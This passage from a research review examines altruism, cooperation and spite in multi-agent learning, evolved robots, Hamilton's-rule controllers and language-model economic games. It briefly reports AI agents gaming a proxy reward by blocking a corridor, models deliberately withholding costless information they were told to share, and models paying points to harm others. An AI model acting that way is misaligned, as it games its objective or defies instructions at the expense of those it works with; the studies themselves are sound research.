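where $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, these are 3, 1, 5 and 0, so the token must be worth at least 1. If the game's rewards were ten times as large, it would have to be worth 10.

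### When agents fail to discover that helping pays

Agents may fail to help because helping reduces their reward or because they never learn that it increases it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) presents a task in which only the second explanation is possible. Two agents each have a locked door but share a single key. Opening a door earns that agent a reward, and both get a larger reward once both doors are open. An agent that has used the key should therefore drop it for the other. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift because neither agent can tell whether the other has dropped the key for it.

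Dropping the key here is mutually beneficial, although they describe such gifts as altruistic. If each door is worth 1, the shared reward is 2. If the second agent uses the key, dropping it earns the first agent 2 more and the second agent 3 more than if the first agent had kept it for the rest of the episode.

Every learning method Malenfant and Richards tested, including independent PPO and several methods designed for teams, did worse than random behaviour at getting both doors open. The agents almost never dropped the key at the right time. When the agents could also see their own previous action, a simpler policy-gradient method learned to open both doors much more often than random agents did, but the other methods still failed. The reward was unchanged, so the simpler method's earlier failure can't have been due to incentives. The study reports joint success and the two agents' combined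 reward, but the rules of the game are simple enough to work out the effects on each agent.

Willis and colleagues found the same problem in Externality Mushrooms, where PPO agents placed directly in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms, although each would have earned more with the cooperative policy. They learned that policy when the researchers added players gradually. In Commons Harvest, even with fully shared rewards, seven agents together earned less than one agent did alone, so the group would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way. Agents may therefore fail to cooperate because they learn poorly, even when cooperating would earn each of them more.

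Comparing fixed policies can help distinguish an agent that has no incentive to help from one that hasn't learned that helping would increase its reward. If a helpful policy earns the agent more reward than its usual policy does with the same partners, the agent has failed to learn a more rewarding policy. If it earns less, incentives are enough to explain why the agent doesn't help, although another helpful policy that nobody has found might still earn more.

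Researchers can also start with agents that already help and see whether training removes the behaviour. The language models in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma at first cooperated more than greedy players do, but stopped after training on their own payoffs. They had already tried cooperating, so a lack of exploration can't explain the change. However, they were playing against copies of themselves that didn't reliably reciprocate, and cooperation lasted when both players had learned to reciprocate. The experiment is good evidence that such training removes help that lowers the helper's own payoff, but not that it removes help in general.

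## Simulation and robot experiments in which agents pay to help

Agents that learn independently tend to stop helping when it lowers their own reward, but researchers have found several ways to build agents that keep helping. The most direct is to add other agents' rewards to the reward each agent is trained on. Hamilton's rule offers a way to set the weight on each agent's reward.

### Rewards weighted by relatedness

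Rosseau and colleagues weight other agents' earnings by relatedness, $h$, the share of places in which two agents' artificial genotypes match. For the genotypes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0], $h = 3/4$. If $r_j$ is the task reward of agent $j$, agent $i$ trains on its inclusive reward:

$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j$$

Suppose these two agents play one round of a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives the other agent $b$. The table uses $c = 1$ and $b = 3$.

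| This agent | Other agent | Task reward | Inclusive reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | $b - c = 2$ | $(1+h)(b-c) = 3.5$ |
| Cooperates | Defects | $-c = -1$ | $hb - c = 1.25$ |
| Defects | Cooperates | $b = 3$ | $b - hc = 2.25$ |
| Defects | Defects | $0$ | $0$ |

Switching from defection to cooperation changes an agent's inclusive reward by $hb - c$, whatever the other agent does. Cooperating therefore increases the reward the agent is trained on whenever $hb > c$, which is Hamilton's rule. With $h = 3/4$, the benefit must be more than 4/3 of the cost. In the table, cooperating lowers the agent's task reward by 1 and raises its inclusive reward by 1.25.

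Rosseau and colleagues tested this reward with Q-learners on networks. In one experiment, 64 agents all played each other. Each had a different combination of six genes, and each gene had two variants. An agent could tell its opponents apart, but it couldn't see their genotypes or remember what they had done. It learned from its inclusive reward to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness to it was above $c/b$. If the benefit is twice the cost, for example, the rule predicts that each agent will help the 21 others that share at least four of its six gene variants. Agents trained on task reward alone always defected.

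In another experiment, agents had to treat all their opponents alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, and the members of each community shared a three-gene genotype that differed from the other communities'. Each agent had nine opponents on average. Cooperation was more common when links between communities were rare, because agents then mostly played members of their own community. If a link between communities is a tenth as likely as a link within one, an agent's average relatedness to its opponents is about 0.75, and helping them all raises its inclusive reward if the benefit is more than about 1.3 times the cost. If both kinds of link are equally likely, average relatedness is about 0.49 and the benefit has to be more than about twice the cost. Some cooperation also appeared among agents trained on task reward alone, so the inclusive reward doesn't account for all of it.

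The match with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising, since Rosseau and colleagues put $h$ into the reward themselves. Their results confirm that simple learners can find the behaviour such a reward favours, but do not show how agents could acquire that reward without an engineer designing it.

### Selection across generations

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used an evolutionary process to design rewards for agents playing Cleanup and Harvest, a game similar to Commons Harvest. Each agent learned from its task reward (apples minus fines) plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from what every player had earned recently. The evolutionary process then copied the more successful reward networks with slight changes, with success measured by task reward alone.

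| Who played together | What selection favoured | Total reward of the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players, each with its own reward network | Networks whose owner earned more | As low as without reward networks in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Players of similar cooperativeness, each with its own network | Networks whose owner earned more | High |
| Random players who all used the same network | Networks whose group earned more | High |

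With random partners, evolution produced selfish reward networks, as theory predicts. Grouping cooperative agents together solved the problem, but only if they also had reward networks. Sharing one network among all five players worked even with random partners, because a network could then succeed only by helping the whole group succeed.

It is less clear that helping was costly for the agents in the two successful versions. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues measured cooperativeness by how much an agent had cleaned in the last episode, so an agent that cleaned more would meet better partners in the next one, which may have made up for the cost. Altruism is more plausible where partners were random, since cleaning couldn't get an agent better partners. But Wang and colleagues report group totals and how equally the players shared them, and neither figure shows what cleaning cost the agent that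 did it.

#### A test with known costs and benefits

Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by setting the cost and benefit themselves. An older experiment with small wheeled robots, described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, did so only in part. A robot earned one point for pushing a small token to a white wall. Pushing a large token there took at least two robots and earned one point for each of the ten robots in the group. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related robots pushed large ones at a cost to themselves. A robot gets one point for helping with either size of token, so any cost must come from the extra time or the wait for a partner, which is hard to quantify.

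In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), eight simulated robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. Each robot's genes were the strengths of the 33 connections in its neural network. One output of the network determined whether the robot kept an item it had delivered or shared it. Keeping the item earned the robot $c$. Sharing it earned the robot nothing and gave the other seven robots $b$ in total, split equally. Sharing an item instead of keeping it therefore had a cost of exactly $c$ to the robot and a total benefit of exactly $b$ to the others.

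The researchers controlled relatedness by filling groups with clones. In their groups, relatedness is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen companion is a clone.

| Copies of each genome in a group of eight | Relatedness |
| --- | --- |
| Eight different genomes | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 |

They ran each combination of these five levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios in 20 separate populations. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to the points it earned, including those it got from robots that shared.

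Sharing evolved in every combination where relatedness was greater than $c/b$, and became rare wherever relatedness was smaller. Where the two were equal, robots still shared about half their items on average, as they had at the start, but populations differed widely. Hamilton's rule predicts this too, because selection then favours neither choice and sharing changes only by chance.

Unlike Rosseau and colleagues, Waibel and colleagues never added one robot's points to another's score. A robot lost points when it shared an item, which made it less likely to pass on its genome. For example, if $c = 1$, $b = 2$ and relatedness is 0.75, a robot loses 1 point by sharing an item. On average, 1.5 of the 2 points it gives away go to its clones, so its genome still gains overall.

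The experiment is good evidence that the rule can hold even when the genetics are complicated. Many mutations had large effects, and the effect of one often depended on other genes, whereas the usual derivations assume small effects that add up. But the payoffs were simple, because what a robot lost and gave by sharing didn't depend on whether others shared. The counterfactual and regression methods agree on cost and benefit in such cases, so the result doesn't settle the dispute about games with synergy.

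Selection can also work against help. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots without memory evolved in pairs for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often, but those paired with unrelated robots helped less than they did when they could not see their partner and could help only by accident.

#### Feeding the young

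*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, without scoring them. The agents ate plants, reproduced when they had enough energy and died when they ran out of it. They didn't learn during their lives. Offspring inherited their parent's neural network with small random changes, so the relatedness of parent and child was close to 1.

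An agent could give 20 units of energy, the amount in one plant, to a neighbour it was facing. A transfer can't create energy, so it can satisfy Hamilton's rule only if the energy does more for the recipient's survival than for the giver's. An active agent uses 1.1 units per step, so 20 units would keep an infant that is about to starve alive for about 18 more steps, while losing them may barely affect a well-fed adult's survival.

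Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied the benefit by making life harder for infants, who got less energy from food or often failed when they tried to eat or move. They estimated the benefit of being fed by comparing the lifespans of infants that received food from others with those of infants that didn't. To find out whether parents favoured their own young, they used

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{feedings of own offspring}}{\text{all feedings}} - \frac{\text{times facing own offspring}}{\text{times facing any agent}}$$

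The subtraction matters because slow-moving infants stay near their parents, so they would get more of the food even if agents fed whoever was in front of them.

Agents fed others more, and more selectively, in simulations where the estimated benefit was higher. The benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12% of the variation in selectivity, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Both relationships weakened when agents couldn't recognise their own offspring, and weakened even more when offspring appeared at random places on the grid. Living near relatives therefore seems to have mattered more than recognising them.

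These two tests are stronger evidence for kin selection than the benefit estimate is. An infant that lives longer has more chances to receive food, so fed infants would tend to live longer even if the food didn't help them survive. The researchers also didn't measure the cost to parents, but assumed it stayed the same because they had changed conditions only for infants.

Whether the feeding was altruistic depends on what counts as the parent's fitness. The parent loses energy, and feeding doesn't help it survive. But if fitness includes reproductive success, counted only by offspring that reach adulthood, feeding a starving infant may increase the parent's fitness, which would make the act mutually beneficial.

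### Controllers that apply Hamilton's rule

Engineers can also program a robot to calculate costs and benefits as it moves. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace reproductive success with progress towards a goal. Each agent $i$ has a task of importance $w_i$, and it may take an action only if

$$C_i \leq \sum_j \frac{w_j}{w_i}\, B_j$$

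Here $C_i$ is the action's cost to the agent's own progress and $B_j$ is its benefit to agent $j$'s progress. The ratio of importance replaces relatedness and, unlike relatedness, can be far greater than 1. The rule also forbids some selfish actions, because an agent that slows a neighbour down must gain at least as much as the harm weighted by this ratio.

In the simplest version, an agent at position $x$ with velocity $u$ and goal $x^*$ makes progress $(x^* - x) \cdot u$, and the cost is the negative of this progress. The agents repel each other at close range, so the benefit is how much an agent changes the push this repulsion gives its neighbour towards the neighbour's goal. The full controller measures both quantities in the same units, by how much an action changes the speed at which each agent approaches its goal.

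The simple cost compares the agent's progress with standing still, so it can miss a sacrifice. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and the agent moves at 1 metre per second. If it heads straight for the goal, its progress is 10. If it veers off by 60 degrees to let a neighbour pass, its progress is 5. The formula then gives a cost of $-5$, which counts as a gain, although the agent has made 5 less progress than it would have by going straight.

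In simulations, two agents that had to swap places could get past each other instead of blocking each other. When one had a less important task, it backed up and took the longer detour. In a simulation with eight agents, one task had an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1, and the other agents moved out of the way of the agent with the most important task. Butler and Egerstedt also prove that if all agents follow the rule and influence each other, the group makes progress overall, weighted by task importance, even while some agents retreat.

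*Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related controller that measures safety instead of progress. The cost is how much an action works against the agent's own safety condition, and the benefit is how much it helps a neighbour meet its own. An agent's safety gets more weight as the agent approaches its limit. In the paper's example, each agent has to stay within 0.5 of the origin, and its safety margin at position $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^2 - x^2)$. With equal priorities, an agent at a distance of 0.3 would weight the safety of a neighbour at 0.49 about 16 times as heavily as its own. In a two-agent simulation, giving one agent a much higher priority left it more safe actions to choose from, while the other stayed within its limit. The helper gave up some safety margin, which reduces its task reward only if it leads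 to an accident or a worse result.

Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, come closest to the counterfactual definition of cost and benefit. Each robot plans a path through a hazardous area. Its utility is the information it gains minus penalties for risk and for covering the same ground as others. If robot $i$ changes its path from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ while the others' paths $x_{-i}$ stay fixed, the cost and the benefit to robot $j$ are

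$$C_i = u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x_i', x_{-i}), \qquad B_{ij} = u_j(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_j(x_i, x_{-i})$$

The robots measure costs and benefits against their current path, over only the next few steps of the plan. Each robot weights a teammate's benefit by the teammate's value relative to its own. In one simulation, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. A low-value robot would accept a cost of 1 if a high-value teammate gained more than 0.375, while a high-value robot would accept the same cost only if a low-value teammate gained more than 2.67.

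The researchers compared this planner with a selfish one in 50 trials for each of five combinations of settings. It explored the map about as well as the selfish planner and kept the robots further apart. In teams with high or mixed values, it also reduced risk weighted by the robots' value. Small wheeled robots then carried out its plans in a laboratory. But the reported averages are for whole teams, so they don't show how much utility the low-value robots gave up.

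Two other projects treat whole teams as the actors. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025), a team gives a robot to another team if the benefit to the other team's mission, weighted by relative importance, exceeds the loss to its own. For example, if a team would lose 2 units of performance and another would gain 5 on a mission half as important, the first team gives up the robot because the weighted benefit of 2.5 exceeds its loss. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) extends this to robots with different abilities. It includes the cost of moving each robot and trains a policy to choose among the transfers that the rule allows.

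### Helpers trained to widen others' choices

All these methods require knowing what the recipient is trying to achieve. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers without this information. They rewarded each helper according to how much choice another agent, the leader, had. One measure of choice was the number of states the leader could reach within $n$ steps. A simpler one was how evenly the leader's policy spread its probability over its next actions.

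In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on it. In a foraging game where picking an apple took two agents, the helper was about as useful as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this was because how much choice the leader had gave the helpers constant feedback, while being caught was rare.

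Giving an agent more choices doesn't always benefit it. When the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor, some helpers with a short planning horizon blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer places to go inside the corridor. This raised the helpers' training reward but kept the leader from getting the apple.

Giving one agent more choices can also reduce the choices available to another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested assistants in grid worlds with a user and a bystander. In between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, helping the user sometimes reduced the bystander's control over its surroundings.

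The helpers in Franzmeyer and colleagues' door and foraging games had no task reward to lose, so under the fourfold table they helped at no cost, although the researchers call them altruistic. A test for altruism could have let the helper collect apples of its own and measured how many it gave up.

### Task reward or training reward

An act that is altruistic when measured in task reward becomes mutually beneficial when measured in training reward if the agents give enough weight to each other's task reward. Suppose two agents each weight the other's task reward by $h$, and one gives up 1 unit of its own task reward so that the other gains 3.

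| Weight $h$ | Effect in task reward (actor, recipient) | Effect in training reward (actor, recipient) | Will the agent learn to do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1, +3 (altruism) | −1, +3 (altruism) | No |
| 0.25 | −1, +3 (altruism) | −0.25, +2.75 (altruism) | No |
| 0.75 | −1, +3 (altruism) | +1.25, +2.25 (mutual benefit) | Yes |

Training reward is the better measure of costs and benefits for predicting behaviour, but it can't distinguish generous agents from selfish ones, because once an agent's behaviour has settled, none of its actions count as altruistic by that measure.

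Extreme weights can make it even less informative. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that some weights turn any game into a fully cooperative one and others turn it into a zero-sum one. With two agents and a weight of 1, both train on the same total reward, so every act that changes it is either mutually beneficial or spiteful. With a weight of $-1$, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so every act that changes the rewards they train on is either altruistic or selfish.

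Task reward shows which agent gives up reward to help and how much the group gains. Adding up training rewards would overstate the group's gain because it counts the same earnings more than once. When both agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with $h = 3/4$, their inclusive rewards add up to 7, but they have earned only 4 between them.

Task reward also shows which agents others can exploit. If one of these agents meets a partner with the same genotype match that cares only about its own payoff, it will cooperate while the partner defects. It loses 1 in every round and the partner gains 3. Its training reward is still 1.25 higher than if it had defected, so further training won't make it stop cooperating.

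## Experiments with language models

When a language model plays a game through a prompt, the points it wins or loses do not change the model, unlike an independent learner or the language models that Piche and colleagues retrained on their own payoffs. If a researcher tells a prompted model that 100 points are available and it gives some away, the cost of that action is only a number in the text.

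Researchers can still use the fourfold table to classify an action as altruistic based on the stated points. But the experiment doesn't train the model to avoid such actions, so the argument that learners stop giving help that lowers their own reward doesn't apply. A model that is generous with stated points may not be giving up anything its training has rewarded.

The answer also depends on what the prompt says about the goal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a stated probability that a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units. When that probability is zero, a payment costs the payer and helps nobody, so it fits none of the four categories. Four of the five models still paid,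 and the table shows the average number of units each player paid when there was no risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, with own payoff as the only goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

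Payments into the common pool were often just the model's default behavior when the prompt left the goal open, even though they looked cooperative. A researcher has to check that somebody gains from a payment before counting it as help.

### Giving points away

The simplest test of costly help is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger who cannot respond. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this game to test one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They averaged the amounts the model might give, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, rather than collecting single answers. Under a neutral prompt, the mean share was 46.4%, compared with about 28% for people.

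Compared with keeping all 100 units, the effect on the model and the recipient is $(-46.4, +46.4)$, which is altruism, but compared with an equal split it is $(+3.6, -3.6)$, which is selfishness. Both measurements cover a single decision, and the recipient's gain is calculated from the rules because no recipient exists.

The share also depended on the prompt, and was 49.1% when the prompt called the model a generous decision maker and 22.1% when it said "selfish" instead. Zhang and colleagues then found patterns of activity inside the model that differed between these two prompts, and strengthened or weakened them under a neutral prompt. This changed the model's choices in other games too. In a game where the model could invest money with another player, who might return some of it, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they shifted the activity in the generous direction and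 fell to 2.8% when they shifted it in the selfish direction.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that reason at length before answering with related models that don't. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives 200. Giving has an effect of $(-100, +200)$. In its public goods game, four players can each put 100 points into a project that doubles the total and splits it equally. A player who contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 in total. Under the rules of each game, both actions are altruistic over one round compared with keeping the points. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model.

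| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

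The reasoning model gave less in every pair, though the drop for Claude was small in two of the games. The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so a test on GPT-4o alone is better evidence of the effect of reasoning. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning first, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%.

But not every model without reasoning is generous. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in four one-round dilemmas, whether or not they used reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time in most of these games, though it had cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, whereas Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal. This may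 not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o was also reasoning step by step in *CoopEval*.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that cooperating could raise a player's own payoff. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07 in the one-round games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and 0.80 when players could sign contracts to pay each other for certain actions. The models' explanations of their choices mostly referred to their own payoffs. Much of this cooperation was therefore probably mutually beneficial, although average payoffs don't measure the effect of any single act.

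Li and Shirado also had groups of four play for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but measuring how much GPT-4o lost by cooperating would require comparing its earnings with what an o1 player would earn in its place with the same three partners.

### Paying to protect another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, calculated exactly what help would cost the helper. One agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a price $k$ to find out which of another agent's options is unsafe. If it pays, the other agent avoids that option and the team earns a reward of 1, of which the helper gets a share $\alpha$. The effect of helping on the helper, compared with answering the easy question, is

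$$\alpha - 0.35 - k$$

With a share of 0.30 and a price of 0.10, the helper loses 0.15 over one game and its partner gains at least 0.70, so helping is altruistic. The partner's gain is assumed from the rules, because the partner follows a script that guarantees these outcomes.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions for each of five models, with different shares and prices. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose the action with the higher payoff for itself. It never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always helped when helping would raise it by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where it would lose by helping, and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both had correctly answered every question about which action gave them the higher payoff, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain why they accepted losses. In some of their written reasons, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority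 to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

This is the clearest case of altruism in stated points by recent models, but it doesn't look like a general willingness to give up points for others. Opus helped in only 14.8% of decisions when the loss was 0.05, less often than across all decisions in which helping lost it points, so its help didn't decline steadily as the loss grew. Fable behaved very differently in a fuller version of the game, where its partner was another language model and both had to find, report and use the information. It paid in 55.6% of cases when the price was zero and in 5.6% when the price was 0.15. The word "unsafe" may also have mattered. A version that described the same payoffs without mentioning safety would test that.

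### Classifying moves in a simulated city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, come closest to using the fourfold table. They placed 225 agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's utility depends only on $\rho$, the share of places taken in its block. Utility is $2\rho$ up to half full and $1.5 - \rho$ above that, so it peaks at 1 in a half-full block.

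Li and colleagues classified every move by whether it raised or lowered the agent's own utility and the utility of the whole system. They calculated the immediate effects on others from where all the agents lived, leaving out any moves that others made in response. For example, if an agent moves from a block of 31 to a block of 19, its own utility falls from 0.88 to 0.80. The 30 agents it leaves gain 0.02 each and the 19 it joins gain 0.04 each, a total of 1.36, so the move is altruistic compared with staying put.

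Their total for the system includes the agent that moves, which can lead them to misclassify the move. If an agent leaves a block of 30 for an empty one, it loses 0.86 and the 29 others gain 0.58 between them. The system loses 0.28, so the move would count as "lose-lose", although it is altruistic. If an agent that lives alone moves into a block of 25, it gains 0.94 and its new neighbours lose 0.50 between them. The system gains 0.44, so the move would count as "win-win", although it is selfish.

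| Model | "Altruistic" moves | "Egoistic" moves | "Lose-lose" moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The "altruistic" column also includes moves that helped the system at no cost to the agent, and the "egoistic" column includes moves that harmed the system without benefiting the agent. Some percentages may be based on few moves. For example, Gemini's figure is what 7 moves out of 13 would give.

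Li and colleagues conclude that some models are inherently altruistic and others are egoists that social influence can improve. But the prompt told every agent to consider both its own utility and the system's, so the differences between models show how they weighed two goals they had been given. The evidence on social influence is mixed. When agents could post on a shared message board, the altruistic share of Qwen2.5-7B's moves rose from 0% to 22.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.1's altruistic share fell from 31.2% to 6.2% and its lose-lose share rose from 3.1% to 36.2%.

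### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether language models help each other when they can't be refusing because of the cost. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and need pieces from the others to complete tasks. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Each agent earns revenue only from its own tasks, but all of them are prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

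Sending a piece that another agent needs therefore helps that agent and, under the rules, has no immediate effect on the sender. Withholding it is the same as doing nothing, so it harms nobody if the baseline is inaction. It does harm the agent that asked, without benefiting the withholder, if the baseline is what the instructions require.

A program that always asked, sent and submitted without delay completed about 204 tasks over 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total, and how many requests the agents answered truthfully in the ordinary game.

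| Model | Ordinary game | Requests answered | Requests automated | Answers automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
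| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers exceed 100% because it also sent pieces nobody had asked for.)

When the program answered every request, o3 completed 94.9% of the possible tasks, so it could ask for information and use it. When the program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the completion rate was 15.2%. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It sent information readily but was poor at asking for it and finishing tasks.

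It is less clear whether o3-mini withheld deliberately. It answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, but did far worse when the program made the requests. Automation produces many more requests, so o3-mini may have coped badly with the volume instead. Yadav and colleagues favour deliberate withholding as the explanation for the weak models in general, because many of the notes the agents wrote before acting contained explicit decisions not to share.

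A small bonus for each truthful answer improved the performance of models that had been withholding information. With the bonus, sending information is mutually beneficial, measured in the stated points. Even without the bonus, sending it might have increased an agent's revenue over the whole game if other agents had replied more readily to those that shared. The group totals don't show whether it would have. To find out, a study would need to change one agent's behaviour and track that agent's revenue.

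### Paying to harm

Li and Shirado also let models give up 6 points to remove 30 from another player. In one game, the model can punish a partner who gave nothing back after receiving 50 points from it. In another, it can punish a stranger who took points from a second stranger, but this doesn't return any points to the victim. Compared with doing nothing, punishing has an immediate effect of $(-6, -30)$, which is spiteful. Here too, the effects follow from the game's rules and are measured over a single decision.

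| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished the stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

Most of these models would accept a loss to harm someone who had behaved badly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the loss to test how much it mattered. An observer with 10 points watches one player divide 30 points with another, and can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of points, from 0 to 9. If the divider keeps 16 points and gives 14, punishment changes the observer's and divider's points by $(-9, -16)$ at the largest loss and $(0, -16)$ at the smallest.

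Liu and colleagues compared four models with more than 1,000 people. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment jumped as soon as a split was slightly unequal, whereas people punished more as splits became more unfair. People also punished less as the price of punishing rose. The models generally responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. At least in this game, a stated cost evidently restrains a prompted model less than a real cost restrains a person. Asking the models to rate their emotions before deciding also made them punish more.

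Punishment that is spiteful at first can benefit the punisher overall if it makes others cooperate later. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a test of this over ten rounds of a four-player public goods game, with the same game without punishment as the baseline. The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.32. Some models punished the highest contributor at the start, before anyone had a history to punish. On average, punishers among the models spent tokens without gaining extra contributions, so their punishment probably remained spiteful over the whole game.

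In all these games, the target might seem to deserve punishment, or the punisher might hope to improve its behaviour. Economists use money-burning games to test people for plainer spite. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) let human participants spend their own tokens to destroy five times as many of someone else's, with no monetary gain to anyone. Language models have rarely played such games, so pure spite is little tested. The nearest case is in *neuralFOMO* (2025), where models allocate points between themselves and an opponent. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. This was spiteful when measured in points, but it is a single example and was a response to the opponent's moves.

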